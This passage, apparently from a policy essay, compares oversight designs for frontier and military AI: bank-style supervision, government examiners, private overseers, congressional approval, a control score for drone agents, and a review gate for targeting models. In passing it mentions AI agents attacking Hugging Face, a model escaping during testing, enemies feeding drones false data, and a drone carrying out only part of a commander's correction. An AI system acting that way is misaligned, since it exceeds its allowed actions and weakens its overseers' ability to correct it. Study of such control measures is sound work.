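Supervision does well on all four tests in principle, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also had access, independent pay and legal power, and they still delayed acting. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's longer paper, argues that governments should use supervision only where nothing else would achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the risks of official discretion, and where supervision could succeed. The bank supervisors' delay casts most doubt on the last condition, and a deadline for acting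 on each serious finding would help to meet it.

### Government examiners and a minimum standard

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give officials less freedom. It covers companies that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks, and no later revision could expose the public to more risk. California's law, by contrast, lets a company weaken its own framework and explain the change afterwards.

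Government examiners would check whether each company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private assessors might later take over much of the compliance checking, but the government would always judge the frameworks themselves. Examiners would run their own tests on models, so they would not have to rely on the company's results.

Companies would also report on how far AI is automating their own research, both every quarter and within four business days of discovering a material change. The reports would include the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and how much of the output a person checks. These deadlines apply only to research automation; for safety incidents, the blueprint says only that companies must report promptly. The four-day limit starts only when the company discovers the change, and OpenAI's staff took two months to realise what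 its agents were doing before the attack on Hugging Face.

The blueprint's payment rules resemble the Gujarat reform. Companies would pay private assessors through a fund run by the regulator, and no assessor could earn more than a set share of its income from one company. In the final phase, the company would choose one assessor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. If their findings differed markedly, a review would follow, so a lenient assessor would risk being caught, much like an auditor facing a back-check.

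In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. That standard may be too strict for slower dangers. The FAA's projection of one 737 MAX crash every three years might not have counted as imminent. The blueprint partly covers such dangers by requiring each framework to state when the company must stop, and by halting work while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute.

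A government could use such a power to punish a company it dislikes. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as a licensing scheme in practice, and proposes putting the power under written rules. Only officials in offices named by law could use it, and a court would soon review their reasons. The order would stay in force while the court considered an extension, so an unjustified halt could still last longer than three days. But the company would get a hearing and could base its arguments on published criteria.

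ARI also concedes that as the number of developers grows, the government probably could not examine every one in every area of risk. It suggests special pay and hiring powers, like those of a national laboratory, and help from private assessors if a healthy market for them develops. The plan sensibly does not depend on that market, since nobody knows whether it will appear. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

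### Private overseers that companies choose

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a single government regulator could adapt fast enough. He proposes that a government commission license several private overseers, each with its own standards. A developer could choose to join one and accept yearly audits. In return, victims could not sue the developer for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models.

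The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from the company's own use of a model, such as an escape during testing. OpenAI would therefore have remained open to lawsuits over the attack on Hugging Face.

This plan leaves developers the most discretion, and competition between overseers could produce better methods of oversight. An overseer that specialises in freely downloadable models, for example, could write standards that suit them. But the plan does badly on independence, because each company picks its overseer, as Gujarat's plants picked their auditors.

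Ball expects some companies to look for a lenient overseer. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes an overseer's licence for negligence, every company that overseer certified should lose its protection from lawsuits. The threat works only if the commission is willing to carry it out, and it is least credible against the overseer with the most business. If that overseer had certified three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had behaved well.

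Voluntary membership also limits how strict the standards can be. If protection from lawsuits saves a developer $50 million a year, the developer has little reason to accept standards that cost it $60 million. Ball points out that certification may also reassure corporate customers, which would give developers reason to accept stricter standards. Even so, the overseer can only withdraw the certificate. It cannot stop a release, and the company can keep selling the model without certification.

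Legislators have since changed the plan. After California's bill stalled, its sponsors said they would revise the legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The law California adopted in September 2026 sets up a framework for independent audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, according to a May announcement by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification.

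In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require private assessment of developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, according to the newsletter article *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Compulsory assessment would stop these developers from opting out when the standards become expensive, but they would still hire their own assessors.

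The newsletter article warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could delay new models as effectively as a ban. To address this, the bill would have GAO study the market's capacity every year, which would reveal a shortage but not fix it. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Others worry more about false reassurance. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Legal protection would make that worse, because victims of a wrongly approved model might be able to sue only the person who misused it.

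### A vote in Congress before deployment

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), published by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes that Congress approve the government's own major AI deployments. O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials, except that both houses would have to pass an ordinary law. O'Keefe is concerned that AI may replace soldiers and civil servants who would refuse to carry out an abuse of power.

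Congress would ban AI from a list of sensitive uses, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. To use a system for one of these, the president would have to send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results and who could operate it. Congress could then permit that system by law, with conditions. Officials who knowingly broke the ban, and suppliers who knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

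Agencies would remain free to develop and test systems without asking for approval. Congress could also approve some later changes in advance, such as security fixes, while forbidding riskier uses. But if replacing the underlying model did not count as a permitted change, an agency might need a new law every few months.

An obvious objection is that Congress is gridlocked and lacks technical knowledge. O'Keefe admits this but thinks automating the executive branch without closer oversight would be worse. The proposal would give Congress a new expert office, with separate majority and minority staff and secure computers for examining classified systems. This would help with expertise but could not make the parties agree. The office could run its own tests, though it would still rely heavily on tests by others, including the executive branch.

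The ban gives Congress a strong position before approval, because a system stays off if Congress does nothing. After approval the president has the advantage, because Congress would have to pass another law to withdraw permission, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. O'Keefe suggests that Congress could set an expiry date or make the approval void if the agency breaks a condition. These limits look essential for dangerous systems, since without them a president could abuse an approved system and veto any bill to stop it.

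### Five institutions and a control score

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, deals with military AI agents that interpret orders, make plans and use tools. The framework divides responsibility among five institutions:

- Developers build the controls.
- Procurement agencies set minimum scores and test agents before buying them.
- Commanders apply the controls during missions.
- National regulators set standards and audit compliance.
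- International bodies agree norms and help to verify treaties.

The agents' systems would continuously calculate a control score between 0 and 1. The score would be the lowest of six measures, including how closely an agent follows corrections and how many agents in a group still respond. As the score fell, software the agents don't control would restrict what they can do.

In a hypothetical mission, eight drones watch a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false data, three assign high confidence to a target the commander has not confirmed, and the score drops from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the target, but one makes only 40% of the intended change, and the score falls to 0.58. The system then limits all eight to reversible actions until the commander corrects the problem.

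Of the five designs, this one is the best at producing information automatically, but it restrains the drones much more firmly than the commander, who receives the information first and sets the budget for irreversible actions. Each such action uses up part of the budget, and the share that remains is one of the six measures behind the drone's score. If a drone has used 3.5 points of a 5-point budget, 30% remains, so its score is at most 0.3 and a person must authorise every action. With a 20-point budget, about 83% would remain, and the drone could carry on as normal if its other measures were also high.

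An enemy could also deliberately lower the score to make the drones passive. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved limits. Commanders might struggle to watch so many measures, and Sahoo proposes studying whether AI could handle the routine monitoring. That would reduce the workload but bring back the problem of AI systems with shared blind spots checking each other. The measures still need testing on real agents.

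### What happens when the overseer is silent

| Design | Information without asking | Independence from the unit | Power to stop | Discretion left to the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Good if data arrives automatically | Strong, apart from the lure of future jobs | Yes | Wide until supervisors intervene |
| Minimum standards | Good, since examiners run tests | Strong at first, weaker if private assessors take over | Yes, with early court review | Wide above the minimum |
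| Private overseers | Depends on the overseer | Weak | No | Widest |
| Vote in Congress | Partial | Strong | Yes, before use | Free to test, restricted in use |
| Control score | Good, but goes to the commander first | Weak | Over the agents, less over the commander | Wide |

Two of the designs restrict the work if the overseer does nothing. A system that needs a vote in Congress stays off without one, and Sahoo's agents may take only reversible actions after a missed or unconfirmed checkpoint. ARI's emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court, so inaction ends the restriction. The default matters because the FAA and the bank supervisors hesitated even when they knew of serious risks. A workable rule has to impose consequences on an overseer who fails to act, without treating that failure as approval.

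### An illustration: a new model in a targeting system

The following illustrative design combines several of these ideas, and nobody has tested it. It covers only the duty to get approval before using a new AI model to find, rank or recommend targets in real operations. The current directive largely leaves the unit to decide whether such software needs a review.

**Who triggers the review.** The targeting system would trigger the review automatically. It would run only model versions on an approved list controlled by the Pentagon's operational testing office. If a programme office installed a different version, the system would block its use in operations and send the testing office a request for review. The inspector general would make unannounced checks that this lock was on, because a unit that controls its own lock can leave it open, as the Air Force did with the locks on its missiles.

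A full review of every small update would be too slow, so the testing office would keep 2,000 secret test cases with known answers, including schools and hospitals near military sites. It would clear an update within a day if no more than 2% of the model's answers differed from those of the last fully reviewed version and the update did not newly mark any protected site as a target. If each update changed a different 1% of the answers, the third would differ from the second by only 1%, but it would get a full review because it differed from the reviewed version by 3%.

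**What the system records.** For each recommendation, the system would log the model version, the sources and dates of the intelligence, what the operator saw and how long the operator took to decide. The testing office would receive a copy at once and keep it on government computers. Wei and Shu (2026) also argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that the state should own the logs and be able to return to an earlier model without the supplier's help. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* for records made at the time of the event, because outside checks otherwise begin too late.

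If the overseer does not respond, the last approved version would keep running during the review, so a delay would postpone an improvement but would not switch off the system.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system sends the request and the test results to the testing office |
| 1 | The office clears a minor update or begins a full review |
| 30 | If the office has not decided, the request goes to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and the defence committees of Congress learn of the missed deadline |
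| 40 | If the Deputy Secretary has not decided either, the request fails, and the Deputy Secretary must explain the silence to the committees in writing |

Delay could still lead to deaths. Suppose the military strikes 100 targets a day and the current model misidentifies one in 500, which adds up to six errors during a 30-day review. If the new model would misidentify only one in 1,000, waiting causes three extra errors. If a fault would make the new model misidentify one in 100, waiting prevents 24 errors. Waiting therefore reduces expected errors when the chance of such a fault is above about 11%, assuming that the review would catch the fault and that troops would otherwise take 30 days to notice it.

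**Who may waive the review, and for how long.** Only the Deputy Secretary could grant a waiver, at the written request of the commander who needs the model. It would cover one operation, last 14 days and be renewable once. The current waiver for autonomous weapons has no time limit. When the new waiver expired, the system would automatically revert to the last approved version. Even with a waiver, the model would first have to run through the test cases, so the Deputy Secretary would know about any protected sites the model marked as targets.

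The testing office and the inspector general would hear of a waiver immediately, and the defence committees within three days, instead of the 30 days the law now allows for autonomous weapons. Each year, the testing office would publish the number of approvals, refusals, waivers and missed deadlines, without naming the systems. The inspector general would also rerun the tests for a random 10% of the updates the office had cleared as minor.

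The programme office would still choose the supplier, the model and the design, and commanders would still decide when to use the system. They would lose only the power to decide whether a new model needs checking. This oversight design would not catch every error. The school in Minab was reportedly on the target list because of an old database entry, which a review of the model might have missed. The log would have recorded the age of the intelligence, but that would have helped only if someone had checked it.

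Staffing is the most serious weakness. If 20 targeting systems each needed two full reviews a year, and each review took three people four weeks, the work would need about 11 full-time staff. Hegseth cut the testing office to 30 civilian posts in May 2025, so the reviews would take up more than a third of its civilian staff, and a Secretary who disliked them could cut the office again. Congress could make another cut harder by requiring the director to tell the defence committees each year whether the budget covers the reviews. GAO's proposed budget certification would similarly alert the committees to inadequate research spending.
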